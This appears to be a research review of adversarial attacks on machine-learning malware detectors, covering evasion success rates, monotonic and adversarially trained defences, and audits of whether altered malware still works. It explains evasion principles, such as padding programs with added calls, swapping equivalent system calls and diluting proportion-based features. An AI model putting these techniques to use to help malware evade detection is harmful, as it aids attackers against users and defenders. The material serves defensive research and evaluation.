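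The researchers then altered real programs and ran them again. The headline figure of up to 99% for working malware comes from 72 evasive runs out of 73 in this test, under the tightest limits on what the attack could add. Under the loosest limits, the same strategy succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs, and a second strategy in 65% of 1,571.

The rate fell, but the number of evasive runs rose from 72 to 806 for the first strategy, because looser limits gave the attack more programs to work on. An attacker who wants to get one particular program through will care about the rate, while one with a large stock of malware may care more about the total. The two strategies also tended to work on different programs. Of the programs for which at least one strategy found an evasive sequence, both succeeded on only about 15%. An attacker who can try both will therefore get more programs past the detector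 than either result suggests, much as Rullo's eleven techniques together left very few samples without an evasive variant.

In a black-box test, the researchers prepared the malware against one network and then submitted it to the other, which had a different design and also looked at the details of each request. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it. However, this second detector did not reliably recognise the original malware at the 0.1% false-positive rate its designers recommended, so the researchers loosened its threshold until it caught at least 96% of the malware. That raised the false-positive rate to between 10% and 32.5%, which is too high for any company to use. The result is evidence that evasive behaviour can carry over to an unfamiliar model, but it is weak evidence about products that work at realistic thresholds.

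### When behaviour varies between runs

A program rarely behaves in exactly the same way twice. The order of its requests depends on how the operating system shares out processor time, what else is running and whether the network responds. Some malware also acts at random or stays dormant for a while to frustrate analysts. This variation makes evasion harder because the attacker uses recorded runs to plan which requests to add, and the next run may be different. An added request that hid a suspicious sequence in the recording may come too early or too late to hide it in the next run. Adding more requests can make the problem worse, since each one depends on the rest of the sequence staying roughly the same.

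*Tarallo* deals with this partly by pushing the score further below the threshold than necessary, which leaves room for variation. The strategy that used several recorded runs was also steadier than the one that used a single long run. Its success rate ranged from 65% to 91% across the different limits, compared with 57% to 99% for the other.

This weakens the argument that one evasive variant is enough. Malware sent to many victims runs separately on each machine, and a vendor may need only one detection to write a signature for it. If a variant evaded detection in 65% of runs and the runs were independent, it would evade detection five times in a row only about 12% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because runs of the same program resemble each other. The original argument still holds for an attacker with a single target, who needs only one undetected run.

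Variation also makes it harder to check that the malware still works. If an altered program behaves differently from the original, the alteration may have broken it, or it may simply have had a different run. The researchers therefore ran each original and each altered program five times. They took the requests that appeared in the original's runs every time and checked whether all of them also appeared somewhere in the altered program's runs:

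O₁ ∩ O₂ ∩ … ∩ O₅ ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A₅.

Each O is the set of requests, with their parameters, from one run of the original program, and each A is the set from one run of the altered program. By this test, 89% of the altered programs kept their behaviour. The researchers call this a lower bound because some of the apparent failures could be due to chance variation.

The test can also pass programs that don't work. A request needs to appear in only one of the altered program's five runs, so a program that usually fails could still pass. The comparison leaves out anything the original didn't do in all five of its runs, so it can miss damage that malware does only under certain conditions. The test also ignores the order of requests. The true share of working programs could therefore be above or below 89%.

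All of these runs took place in a sandbox on Windows 7 virtual machines, with a five-minute limit and a script that clicked the buttons a user might click. The comparison therefore omits any behaviour that starts later or depends on a real user's files or network. On a victim's computer, the altered malware could do things that give it away, or fail at a task it never attempted in the sandbox. The researchers call their analysis preliminary. They conclude that such attacks are possible but that disguising the behaviour of existing malware is difficult, and they consider current antimalware products very robust.

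## The view that defenders can build on the constraint

Because it is easier to add to malware than to remove parts from it, defenders can design a detector around this imbalance. It would use only properties that an attacker can't change without breaking the program, or can change only in ways that make the program look more malicious. Some researchers build this limit into the detector's structure. Others instead train the detector on the changes that attackers can make.

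### Features that move in one direction

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to Windows malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They considered how easily an attacker could change each feature used by an earlier detector. For example, an attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a file, but would struggle to get that company to sign malware. By contrast, an attacker can easily add an unused library function to a program's imports, but can't easily remove one the program needs.

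They dropped the features that attackers can set freely, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept eight of the 13 categories, one of them only in part. They then coded each remaining feature so that easy changes could only raise its value. For instance, the signature feature is 1 when a trusted signer has not signed the file, so stripping a signature raises it from 0 to 1.

Finally, they trained a boosted-tree model under the rule that raising a feature may never lower the score. A detector that obeys this rule is monotonic. If no feature in x′ is lower than in x, then

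h(x) ≤ h(x′).

An attacker who can only raise features can therefore never lower the score.

Incer and colleagues trained on earlier scans and tested on later ones, using 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware, and an ordinary one with all the features caught 74.6%. The gap, which they call "the cost of security", ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across five test dates. The monotonic detector also had only about half as many features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from requiring monotonicity.

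They recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a file if either did. This caught 73% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and the permitted changes can't hide any of those programs. An attacker could still hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary detector caught.

Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 and also runs its monotonic models beside ordinary ones. The monotonic models catch less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. That shows the models were useful, but not how often attackers got past all of them. Microsoft also describes malware with valid signatures that attackers had obtained by posing as legitimate businesses. Its monotonic models ignore signatures, whereas Incer and colleagues' model counts a signature from a short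 list of well-known signers in a file's favor, assuming that attackers can't get one.

The rule also suits detectors that watch a program run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which each new line of a program's activity log can only raise its score. Later harmless-looking activity can't hide earlier suspicious behaviour, and the detector can raise an alarm while the program is still running.

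### What makes a detector robust

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. They begin with a set M of changes that an attacker can make while keeping the malware working. For two programs P and P′, they write

P ≤ P′

if the attacker can turn P into P′ using changes from M, in any number and any order. This orders programs by what an attacker can reach, and the size of the change plays no part.

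The ordering differs from that of numbers in two ways. Two programs may be unrelated, because the attacker can't turn either into the other. The attacker may also be able to turn each of two different programs into the other, for instance by renaming something and then changing the name back.

A detector is robust against M if its alarm survives every reachable change. In the notation used earlier, where φ turns a program into its feature vector, h gives the score and t is the threshold, this means that whenever P ≤ P′,

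if h(φ(P)) ≥ t, then h(φ(P′)) ≥ t.

The definition concerns only programs that the detector flags before any change, so a detector that never flags anything also satisfies it. Robustness in this sense has to be considered together with accuracy.

Proposition 1 in the paper states that a detector is robust if its feature mapping and its classifier are both monotonic. The feature mapping is monotonic if no change in M can lower any feature. If the attacker turns P into P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every feature because the mapping is monotonic, and h(φ(P)) ≤ h(φ(P′)) because the classifier is monotonic. A score that started at or above the threshold therefore stays there.

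Many common features fail the first condition. Suppose 40 of the 100 readable characters in a file are typical of malware. If the attacker adds 100 other characters, the share of suspicious characters drops from 40% to 20%, although their count stays at 40. Gimenez and colleagues therefore consider histograms and proportions fragile and advise against them.

### Two interchangeable calls

A detector that relies on counts can also fail if an attacker can swap one counted item for another. Suppose a program can open a file through either of two system calls, A and B, that do the same job. A made-up detector computes the score 2a + b, where a and b are the number of times each call appears, and flags programs that score 5 or more. The detector is monotonic, since an extra call of either kind raises the score.

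A malicious program that calls A three times has a = 3 and b = 0, so it scores 6 and the detector flags it. If the attacker replaces two of those calls with calls to B, then a = 1 and b = 2, the score falls to 4, and the detector doesn't flag the program. The classifier meets its condition in Proposition 1, but the features don't meet theirs, because each swap lowers a by one.

The defender can fix this by replacing the two counts with their sum, s = a + b, and computing the score as 2s. The sum is 3 before and after the swaps, so the score stays at 6, and adding unnecessary calls of either kind only raises it. However, the detector can no longer distinguish A from B, even if malware authors prefer one of them. Incer and colleagues similarly merged two ways of loading a library into a single feature because attackers can easily switch between them.

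Proposition 2 shows that such a repair always exists for a robust detector. However complicated the detector is, it can take the form of a step g that converts the original features into new ones, followed by a monotonic classifier. A simple way to see this is to let g produce a single new feature, which is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it does not. Because the detector is robust, no change in M can move this feature from 1 to 0, so the feature is monotonic. The classifier that raises an alarm when the feature equals 1 is monotonic as well, and it gives exactly the original verdicts. (The proof in the paper ranks programs by score instead of verdict, and so assumes that the score never falls, which is slightly more than the definition of robustness requires.)

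So, with the right features, a defender can in principle consider only monotonic detectors without ruling anything out. But the proposition doesn't show how to find those features, because its proof derives g from a robust detector that the defender already has. It also doesn't guarantee that an accurate robust detector exists for a given set of changes.

### Forty features against thousands

Gimenez and colleagues first tried choosing features by hand. They picked 40 that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to reduce, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports, along with signs of tampering such as a removed signature. They compared these with the EMBER feature set, which has several thousand features chosen without regard to attackers.

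They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs and tested on 55,000 malicious and 4,611 harmless ones. They ran eight automated attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious programs the model had caught. The table gives each model's robustness and its ROC AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

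| Model | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 100% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| Monotonic neural network | 100% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 99.0% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 100% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 92.7% |
| Random forest | 98.5% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.5% | 0% | 83.7% | 88.6% |

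The paper defines robustness as the share of decisions that at least one attack evaded. This seems reversed, because the nearest-neighbour model on EMBER features scores 0% even though, according to the text, every attack on it succeeded. The figures make sense if robustness is the share of programs still detected after all eight attacks.

On the 40 features, both monotonic models were fully robust, as Proposition 1 predicts, but much less accurate. The monotonic network's AUC was 21 points below the ordinary network's, and the monotonic boosted trees' AUC was 16 points below that of the ordinary ones. Most of the ordinary models also resisted nearly every attack once they used these features, so most of the robustness in this test came from the choice of features. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise, with an AUC of 94.6% and robustness of 98.5%. Its robustness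 is not guaranteed, however. Three of the 200 programs evaded it within a few minutes of automated attack, and a more patient attacker might do better.

On EMBER features, the monotonic network was less robust than the ordinary one, still detecting 143 of 200 programs while the ordinary network detected 164. Proposition 1 doesn't apply here, because EMBER contains histograms and proportions that an attacker can lower by adding material. The monotonic rule probably made this worse. An ordinary network may treat a low value of some feature as suspicious, so an attacker who lowers it may raise the score by accident. In a monotonic network, lowering a feature can only reduce the score or leave it unchanged. Monotonic boosted trees were also no more robust on EMBER, at 73.5% against 75.0% for ordinary trees.

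### Learning the right features

Choosing 40 features by hand took expert knowledge of Windows malware, and Gimenez and colleagues note that others would need their own experts to repeat it in another field. Their second method, ERDALT, tries to learn the conversion g from examples of altered malware. (The name stands for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation".)

For each example, the defender subtracts the original program's feature vector from the altered one's. The difference δ shows what the change did to the features. In the example with two calls, replacing one A with one B gives δ = (−1, +1). ERDALT passes the features through a linear layer L, which forms weighted sums of them, and then through a monotonic network. During training, a penalty pushes L towards weights for which

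L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known δ.

The sum a + b satisfies this, because −1 + 1 = 0. A layer that ignores both counts also satisfies it, and ERDALT can discard features this way if no useful combination of them is safe.

According to Proposition 3, ERDALT is robust if there are finitely many differences δ and the defender knows them all during training. An attacker who makes several changes in a row shifts the feature vector by δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ. Because L is linear, its output shifts by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ), and none of these terms is negative. The inputs to the monotonic network therefore never fall, so the score never falls either.

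The proof holds only if each kind of change has a limited set of effects, whatever program the attacker applies it to. This is true of swapping two calls but not of changes to proportions, because the same added text lowers a proportion much more in a short file than in a long one. The defender must also have seen every relevant change, and the training penalty must have brought every L(δ) to zero or above. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified.

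On EMBER features, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and robustness of 96.0%. Robustness fell to 91.0% without the monotonic rule, and to the 71.5% shown in the table with the rule but without the linear layer. The rule helped only when the linear layer had first transformed the features to suit it.

Gimenez and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dropping every feature that any of their 1,033 altered programs had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features had an AUC of 95.2%, and no attacks succeeded against it, so it beat ERDALT on both measures. With adversarial training, a random forest had an AUC of 97.6%, and about 95% of attacks on adversarially trained models failed. Each test used only 200 programs, so the true evasion rate could still be about 1% even when no attack succeeded. All of these methods learned from examples of attacks, so the results show how well they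 handle familiar changes.

### Reducing the cost of the guarantee

A monotonic detector is less accurate because it can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of some malicious app and a few more, the detector must give the harmless one at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one.

This happens less often when the detector records more detail. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found that 32% of the Android malware they studied was in this position when the detector recorded 10,000 features, 14% when it recorded 100,000, and 3% when it recorded every feature string in the app.

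The detector MalSets reads all of an app's strings, including ones that first appeared after training. It turns each string into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value at each position across all the strings. If a malicious app's strings give (0.9, 0.2) and the attacker adds code whose strings give (0.1, 0.7), the result is (0.9, 0.7). Added strings can raise a value but never lower one. A final layer with no negative weights turns the result into a score, so added strings can't lower the score either. The part that processes individual strings needs no restriction, so the model has more freedom to learn than if every layer had to be monotonic.

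They trained several detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 later months, updating the models each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives the F1 scores of each ordinary design and its monotonic version.

| Design | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

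All these scores are low, probably because apps changed a great deal after 2021. The monotonic rule still cut MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, but left it slightly ahead of the ordinary neural network. An attacker who knew the model in full and could add up to 100 pieces of code per app evaded the ordinary versions almost every time and the monotonic ones never. The attacks used precomputed effects of each addition on the features. The monotonic result is mathematically guaranteed, so the test mainly confirms that the detectors work as designed.

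The guarantee that adding features cannot lower the malware score must hold across the whole model. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built monotonic neural networks by forbidding negative weights. They argued that it is enough for the final layer to have no negative weights or inputs, although in practice they restricted every layer. Herzog and colleagues tried restricting only the final layer of an Android network, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time. This is possible because added features can lower the final layer's inputs, which lowers the score.

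*Mal2GCN* (2021) describes the same problem in a detector that analyses which functions in a program call which others. The detector has two parts and resisted added code only when neither part had negative weights. *Mal2GCN* also cites studies that evaded a raw-byte network of the kind Fleshman and colleagues had proposed.

Defenders can also aim for a weaker guarantee than full monotonicity. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) treats full monotonicity as a very strong requirement, citing the drop in detection that Incer and colleagues measured. It proposes narrower properties that limit where in a PDF file the attacker may insert or delete material. One covers deletions anywhere within two branches of the document's structure. The defender gives up protection against some changes in the hope of keeping more accuracy.

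### Training only on feasible changes

Adversarial training can follow the same principle without a monotonic model. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) worked on a neural network that is one component of a widely used commercial antivirus product. The network takes as input sandbox reports, which record what a program did while it ran, including the files and registry keys it touched and the commands it executed.

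Tsingenopoulos and colleagues first decided which changes to a report an attacker could cause without breaking the malware. Attackers can add entries of every kind. They can replace most kinds, such as file names, if they make the same replacement everywhere in the report. They can't safely replace the system functions that the program loads, and the researchers ruled out removing anything because that would mean rewriting the source code.

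Their method, AutoRobust, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent makes permitted changes to the reports and earns a reward when the detector's score falls. The researchers add the altered reports to the training data, labelled as malware, and retrain the detector. They repeat this 15 times, each time with a new, untrained agent. To test the final detector, they train one more agent and let it attack reports that neither it nor the detector has seen.

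One version of the detector separated malware from harmless programs, and the other assigned programs to classes such as malware families. An attack succeeded if it lowered the detector's probability for the correct class to 0.5 or less. Before hardening, the success rate was 74% to 80% against the first version and about 100% against the second. After hardening, it was 0% against both when the agent could make up to 1,000 changes. With up to 2,000 changes, it was 1.6% against the first and 0.5% against the second. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%. The often-quoted fall from about 100% to about 0% comes from the second version, where an attack could succeed just by hiding which family a program belonged to.

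Ordinary adversarial training did almost nothing, leaving the attack success rate at about 72% for the first version and almost 100% for the second. That method follows the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would move the score, whether or not an attacker could make those changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that it hardened the network against reports that no attacker would or could produce.

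The hardened networks also came to rely on different evidence. Before retraining, the malware-or-harmless version based many of its decisions on file names, which an attacker can change. Afterwards it relied less on files and more on registry keys and loaded system functions. In the other version, loaded functions, the only kind of entry the agent couldn't replace, became the most important evidence. So the training led the detector towards the features attackers find hardest to change, although nobody had specified which ones those were.

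Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a guarantee they call p-robustness. An attacker receives a reward of 1 for each program that evades the detector within a fixed number of steps, and 0 otherwise. If the best possible attacker earns 1 − p on average, the detector is robust with probability p. For example, if that attacker succeeds with 3% of programs, p is 0.97.

This guarantee holds for one detector, a fixed set of changes that preserve the malware's behaviour, and a fixed limit on steps. It also requires the best possible attacker, and an agent that learns by trial and error may not find the best strategy. If such an agent succeeds 0% of the time, a better one might still succeed, so the measured p is an upper limit on the true p. The step limit also seems to matter, since the success rate rose from 0% to 1.6% with twice as many changes. A monotonic detector's guarantee covers any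 number of permitted changes and doesn't depend on how well the attacker searches.

The experiments also have limits. The researchers altered reports rather than the programs behind them, because they estimated that running every altered program in a sandbox would take about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for reports. They tested the corresponding changes on a handful of real programs. Their malware came from only three families, which they chose because they show malicious behaviour without an internet connection. A network that has to recognise only three families may be easier to harden than one that faces the full variety of malware.

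### Changes that nobody listed

All of these guarantees depend on a list of changes the defender draws up in advance. If attackers find a change that isn't on the list, the proofs no longer apply. Protection can then fail suddenly, because one new change may lower many features at once. Packing, for example, compresses or encrypts a program's contents until the program runs, so a static detector may see few of the features it relied on. Adversarial training has the same weakness, as *REPLICANT* showed with attacks that used more kinds of change than the defender had trained on.

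Researchers have answered this problem in several ways. Gimenez and colleagues state that their certificate holds as long as defenders keep the list up to date as attackers' abilities change. AutoRobust accepts any set of changes that preserve a program's behaviour, so a defender who learns of a new one can add it and retrain. Both assume that defenders learn of a new change soon enough for the update to matter.

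Fleshman and colleagues argue that the defence is worthwhile even if it covers only additions. Attackers use additions because they are easy and they work, so a detector that stops them forces attackers to "step up" to something harder. For packed programs, they point to dynamic analysis, which can observe what a program does after it unpacks itself. Incer and colleagues don't claim a perfect defence either. They want to raise the cost of evasion, ideally until attacks are unprofitable, but their experiments measured detection rates, not attackers' costs.

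Herzog and colleagues treat removal and obfuscation as feasible but outside their guarantee. They call it an open problem to remove malicious features from a real program without breaking it. If that stays difficult, a guarantee against additions covers much of what attackers can do automatically.

However, the difficulty depends on the attacker. The 40 hand-picked features are hard to reduce for someone who has only the finished program, such as a criminal who rents malware from its author. The author has the source code and can rewrite the parts that the detector relies on. Gimenez and colleagues assume an attacker without the source code, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues exclude changes to it, so neither guarantee covers an author who rewrites it.

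## Do modified programs still work when tested?

If an attacker's changes break a malicious program, a detector is right to score it as harmless. An attack success rate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the altered programs still work. Some researchers ran every program several times, some checked only that the file was well formed, and some checked nothing.

### Why "still works" means "passed these tests"

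No method can correctly determine, for any two programs, whether they behave the same. If one existed, it could also be used to tell whether any program Q ever finishes. Program A would steal the passwords saved on a computer. Program B would first run Q, hiding everything Q does, and then steal the same passwords. If Q finishes, A and B do the same thing, but if Q runs forever, B never steals the passwords. Comparing A and B would therefore show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no general procedure can do this for every program, so the method can't exist either.

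A theorem from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, reviews several cases that matter to defenders, including recognising viruses and finding behaviour that waits for a trigger. The trigger problem also affects anyone who tests altered malware, because no general method can find every trigger that would set off the damage.

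These results rule out a method that can compare any two programs, but some pairs are easy. An attacker may also use only changes that provably preserve a program's behaviour. But the proof covers the change as designed, and the software that makes the change may have bugs.

In practice, researchers run both programs and compare them. If the two differ on one input, they are not equivalent, but if they agree on a thousand inputs, they may still differ on the next. This is why Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a chosen set of tests. The functional rate is the share of altered programs that pass:

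functional rate = programs that pass the test ÷ programs tested.

The share of modified programs that still work means little unless the researchers also say which test they used. The same programs may score 100% when the test is whether the file opens, and 60% when it is whether the program makes the same requests to the operating system as the original.

### Four levels of testing

The weakest test checks the file's format without running it. A checker can confirm that the header, the sections and the list of outside functions the program uses are valid, but a well-formed file can still crash as soon as it starts.

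A smoke test checks that the program installs and sometimes that it starts. This catches badly damaged files, but an Android app can install without trouble and then fail the first time the system tries to load its code.

A tester can also run the program for a while and read the operating system's error logs. A log without fatal errors shows that the program kept running, but the log may look the same if the malicious code has stopped working. That code often runs in the background, without showing anything on the screen or adding a log entry.

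The most demanding of the four is to compare traces, the recorded requests that the original and altered programs make to the operating system. This comes closest to observing the malicious behaviour itself, but it covers only what the original did during the recording.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues reviewed ten earlier Android attacks and found that none had compared traces. Two had checked only that the altered app could be rebuilt.

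Studies of defences can have the same gap. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports results for attacks that it describes as preserving a Windows program's function. Its four checks cover only the file's structure, its sections, its list of imported functions and how random its bytes look. The paper does not report running any altered program, and the detector it defends worked from feature vectors that others had extracted. Its claim of preserved functionality therefore rests on only the weakest level of testing.

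The paper's combined pass rate of 92.4% is the average of the four separate rates. The share of files that pass all four checks can't exceed the lowest of those rates, 87.3%, and could be as low as 69%. The paper also reports that 24.9% of attacks succeeded overall, but multiplying the raw success rate of 29.3% by 92.4% gives 27.1%. The printed figure matches multiplying by the pass rate twice, as do the figures for each of the four checks. The error is small, but it makes the defence look slightly better than it was.

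### Early evidence from Windows

*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) listed 19 earlier studies of attacks on Windows detectors. Of the 14 that altered real programs, only two verified that the programs still worked.

Song and colleagues then tested a widely available framework for altering Windows malware. They applied one change at a time to 50 malicious programs, ran the results in a sandbox and compared their behaviour with the originals'. Only 93 of the 253 altered programs still behaved as before, so a single change broke about 63% of them.

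One kind of change did almost no harm, leaving 45 of 48 programs intact. Excluding that change, the framework broke 77% of the programs. Three quite different changes each left 11 of 47 programs working, which suggests that most of the damage came from how the software rewrote files rather than from the particular change. Song and colleagues also blamed the rewriting. When they wrote their own, more careful version of the changes, 217 of 225 programs (96%) kept their behaviour.

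Most of the breakage thus came from a fault in one piece of software, which better engineering removed. That fits the argument that attackers can overcome the difficulty of keeping malware working. But it also means that success rates from the older framework could have been far too high if nobody had run the modified programs.

Both rates describe programs with a single change, but an attack may make several. If each change independently left a program working 96% of the time, about two-thirds of programs would still work after ten changes. This is a rough estimate at best, because a program that still works after one change may well still work after the next. Song and colleagues found that one or two changes were often enough to evade a detector, so a loss close to the single-change rate is probably more typical.

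### The Android audit

In June 2026, Scano and colleagues applied stricter tests to three published Android attacks and to their own. The published attack by Pierazzi and colleagues (the "add-only attack" below) only adds code to an app. The other two published attacks were a 2020 attack by Li and Li and a 2023 attack by He, Xia and colleagues that needs no inside knowledge of the detector.

For each altered app, they ran the original on a phone while software imitated a user working through the app's screens. They recorded the calls it made to a chosen set of security-relevant Android functions. They then reset the phone and did the same with the altered app. The altered app failed if the log showed a fatal error, if code that was supposed to stay inactive had run, or if a function the original had called was missing. In symbols, the last condition requires

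O ⊆ A,

where O is the set of monitored functions that the original called and A is the set that the altered app called.

| Attack | Built and installed | No crash in the logs | Traces match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-only attack, original software | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Add-only attack, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Add-only attack, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
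| Li and Li (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| He, Xia and colleagues (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| The auditors' own attack | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

When Scano and colleagues ran the software from Pierazzi and colleagues, it built only 4 of 100 apps against the standard detector and none against the hardened one. In the original experiments, it had finished 73% to 90% of the apps. Scano and colleagues traced the failures to the software's dependence on particular versions of other tools, a problem they couldn't fully fix even after contacting the original researchers. This result therefore shows how badly research software can age, but it is weak evidence about how well the attack originally worked.

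In the next row, after one repair, every app built, installed and evaded the detector, but every app that the auditors ran crashed at startup because Android refused to load some of the added code. Pierazzi and colleagues had smoke-tested their apps on an emulator. The auditors used a phone with Android 11, and an older version of Android may have tolerated the faulty code. Either way, a 100% success rate on that phone would have counted apps that crashed at startup.

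After a second repair, no app crashed. Scano and colleagues report in their table that 32 of the 50 apps matched their originals on traces, but write 38 in their text, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%. Either way, at least 12 apps didn't make all the calls that their originals had made. This is direct evidence against the claim that adding code that never runs leaves a program unchanged by design. Scano and colleagues attribute the differences to the conditions that keep the added code from running, which the app still has to evaluate.

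Li and Li's software built no working apps from the auditors' data, so the auditors tested apps that Li and Li had published. Those apps had already been built, so their perfect score in the first column was almost guaranteed. Thirty of the 50 crashed, and only eight passed the trace test. Four of the six rows have a perfect score for building and installing, but their trace scores range from 0% to 92%, so a smoke test could not have distinguished these attacks.

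### Correcting the success rate

An attack succeeds only if the altered program both evades the detector and still works. Scano and colleagues estimate this by multiplying:

corrected success rate = raw success rate × functional rate.

Against one research detector, the attack by He, Xia and colleagues had a raw success rate of 84%. Its functional rate on traces was 28 of 50, or 56%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.84 × 0.56 = 0.47, so about 47% of the malware would evade the detector and still work. Scano and colleagues report 48%, and most of their corrected figures for this attack fit a functional rate closer to 57%, perhaps because 28 is a rounded average over two collections of apps.

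Multiplying the two rates is exact if the researchers measured the functional rate on apps that had evaded. The auditors drew their sample at random from apps altered to evade several detectors, and some of those may have failed to evade. If 84 of 100 apps evade and 56 of 100 work, then between 40 and 56 do both. The estimate of 47 assumes that evading and working are unrelated, but they may be related, since an app that needs many changes to evade has more chances to break.

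Failed builds are another difficulty. Only 66 of 100 apps altered by this attack built and installed, and the correction leaves that out. The 50 apps in the later tests seem to have come from the 66. Of those 50, 42 ran without crashing, whereas a random 50 from the full hundred would have included only about 33 that could be installed at all. If the raw 84% includes apps that could not be installed, the corrected rate should be

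0.84 × 0.66 × 0.56 = 0.31.

If the 84% already counts those apps as failures, the 47% figure is correct. The paper doesn't make clear whether it does, so the data are consistent with any figure from 31% to 47%, even before accounting for chance.

Applying the same correction to the add-only attack gives a rough idea of what the original experiment might have shown under a stricter test. At a functional rate of 64%, the original evasion rate of 73% to 90% would fall to between 47% and 58%, so about half of the detected malware would still have got through and worked. This is only an illustration, because the functional rate comes from repaired software, different apps and a newer phone.

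### How far to trust the audit

With only 50 apps per attack, the measured rates are uncertain. An observed rate of 56% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 69%, which puts the corrected rate of 47% between roughly 35% and 58%. The differences between attacks are larger than this uncertainty, and the gap between 46 of 50 and 28 of 50 is unlikely to be due to chance.

All the tests used one phone model and one version of Android. The auditors chose apps made for that version or a slightly older one, and excluded apps that were compressed or encrypted. They preferred a real phone because some malware recognises emulators. But an altered app that works on this phone may fail on another, or the reverse.

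Each run lasted four minutes. If the original app did nothing malicious in that time, for example because it was waiting for a remote server, the altered app could still pass after losing all of its malicious code. This would make the functional rates too high for every attack, including the auditors' own.

Other errors make the rates too low. Programs vary from run to run, so an altered app might miss a call by chance. *Tarallo* ran each program five times for this reason, but Scano and colleagues compared single runs and report no test of an original against itself. Their own attack provides a partial check, because its apps came from the same originals as the add-only attack's and went through the same procedure, yet only four of 50 failed. Chance variation can hardly explain the add-only attack's 18 failures if it caused at most four in this group. The check doesn't cover Li and Li's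 apps, which came from a different collection and may have run poorly on the phone even before anyone altered them.

The auditors were also promoting a competing attack, so they had a reason to find fault with the others. They did repair the add-only attack twice when they could have reported that it produced nothing, and they counted their own attack's four failures as failures. But they blamed those four on faults in the tools for unpacking and monitoring apps, unrelated to their changes, and similar faults may explain some of the failures they attribute to the rival attacks. An audit by researchers without an attack of their own would be more convincing.

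Their results for their own attack support the opposing view that working malware can still evade detection. On apps from 2018, the attack evaded four research detectors 94% to 100% of the time within 40 queries, or 86% to 92% after the correction. On apps from 2020 to 2022, it evaded three detectors 85% to 96% of the time, or 78% to 88% after the correction. The audit greatly lowers the success rates of older attacks, but it gives defenders no reason to expect attacks in general to fail the stricter test.

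### Allowing for chance variation

Researchers working on Windows malware have dealt with variation between runs more systematically. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) describes a method that first measures how much a program differs from itself. The researchers ran each original twice in a sandbox and recorded the sequence of requests it made to the operating system. They then counted the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other and divided by the length of the longer one:

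dist(x, y) = edit distance between x and y ÷ length of the longer sequence.

The distance is 0 for identical sequences and 1 for sequences with nothing in common. An altered program passed if its distance from the original was below a threshold, which was the value that 99.5% of the original pairs stayed within.

Between 91% and 94% of the altered programs kept their behaviour by this test, depending on the detector they had been altered to evade, compared with 39% to 51% for a rival attack. The test covered a random tenth of the programs that had evaded detection. Chance explains very little of the 6% to 9% that failed, since only about one original program in 200 would fail when compared with itself. The researchers examined failures by hand and found that some programs were built in unusual ways that the attack had not allowed for.

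The threshold is much worse at catching partial damage, because the same number applies to all programs and is set by the most erratic ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a program makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 carry out the theft. If the alteration removes only the theft, the distance is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05, and the program passes easily. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't guarantee strict equivalence.

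*PhantomCall* (2026) applied the same method to 1,706 altered Windows programs, running each original twice and each altered version once. Of the altered programs, 147 (8.6%) failed. Of these, 64 behaved too differently from the original. The other 83 made fewer than 20 requests, although their originals had made at least 20 in both runs, so they probably crashed or stopped early.

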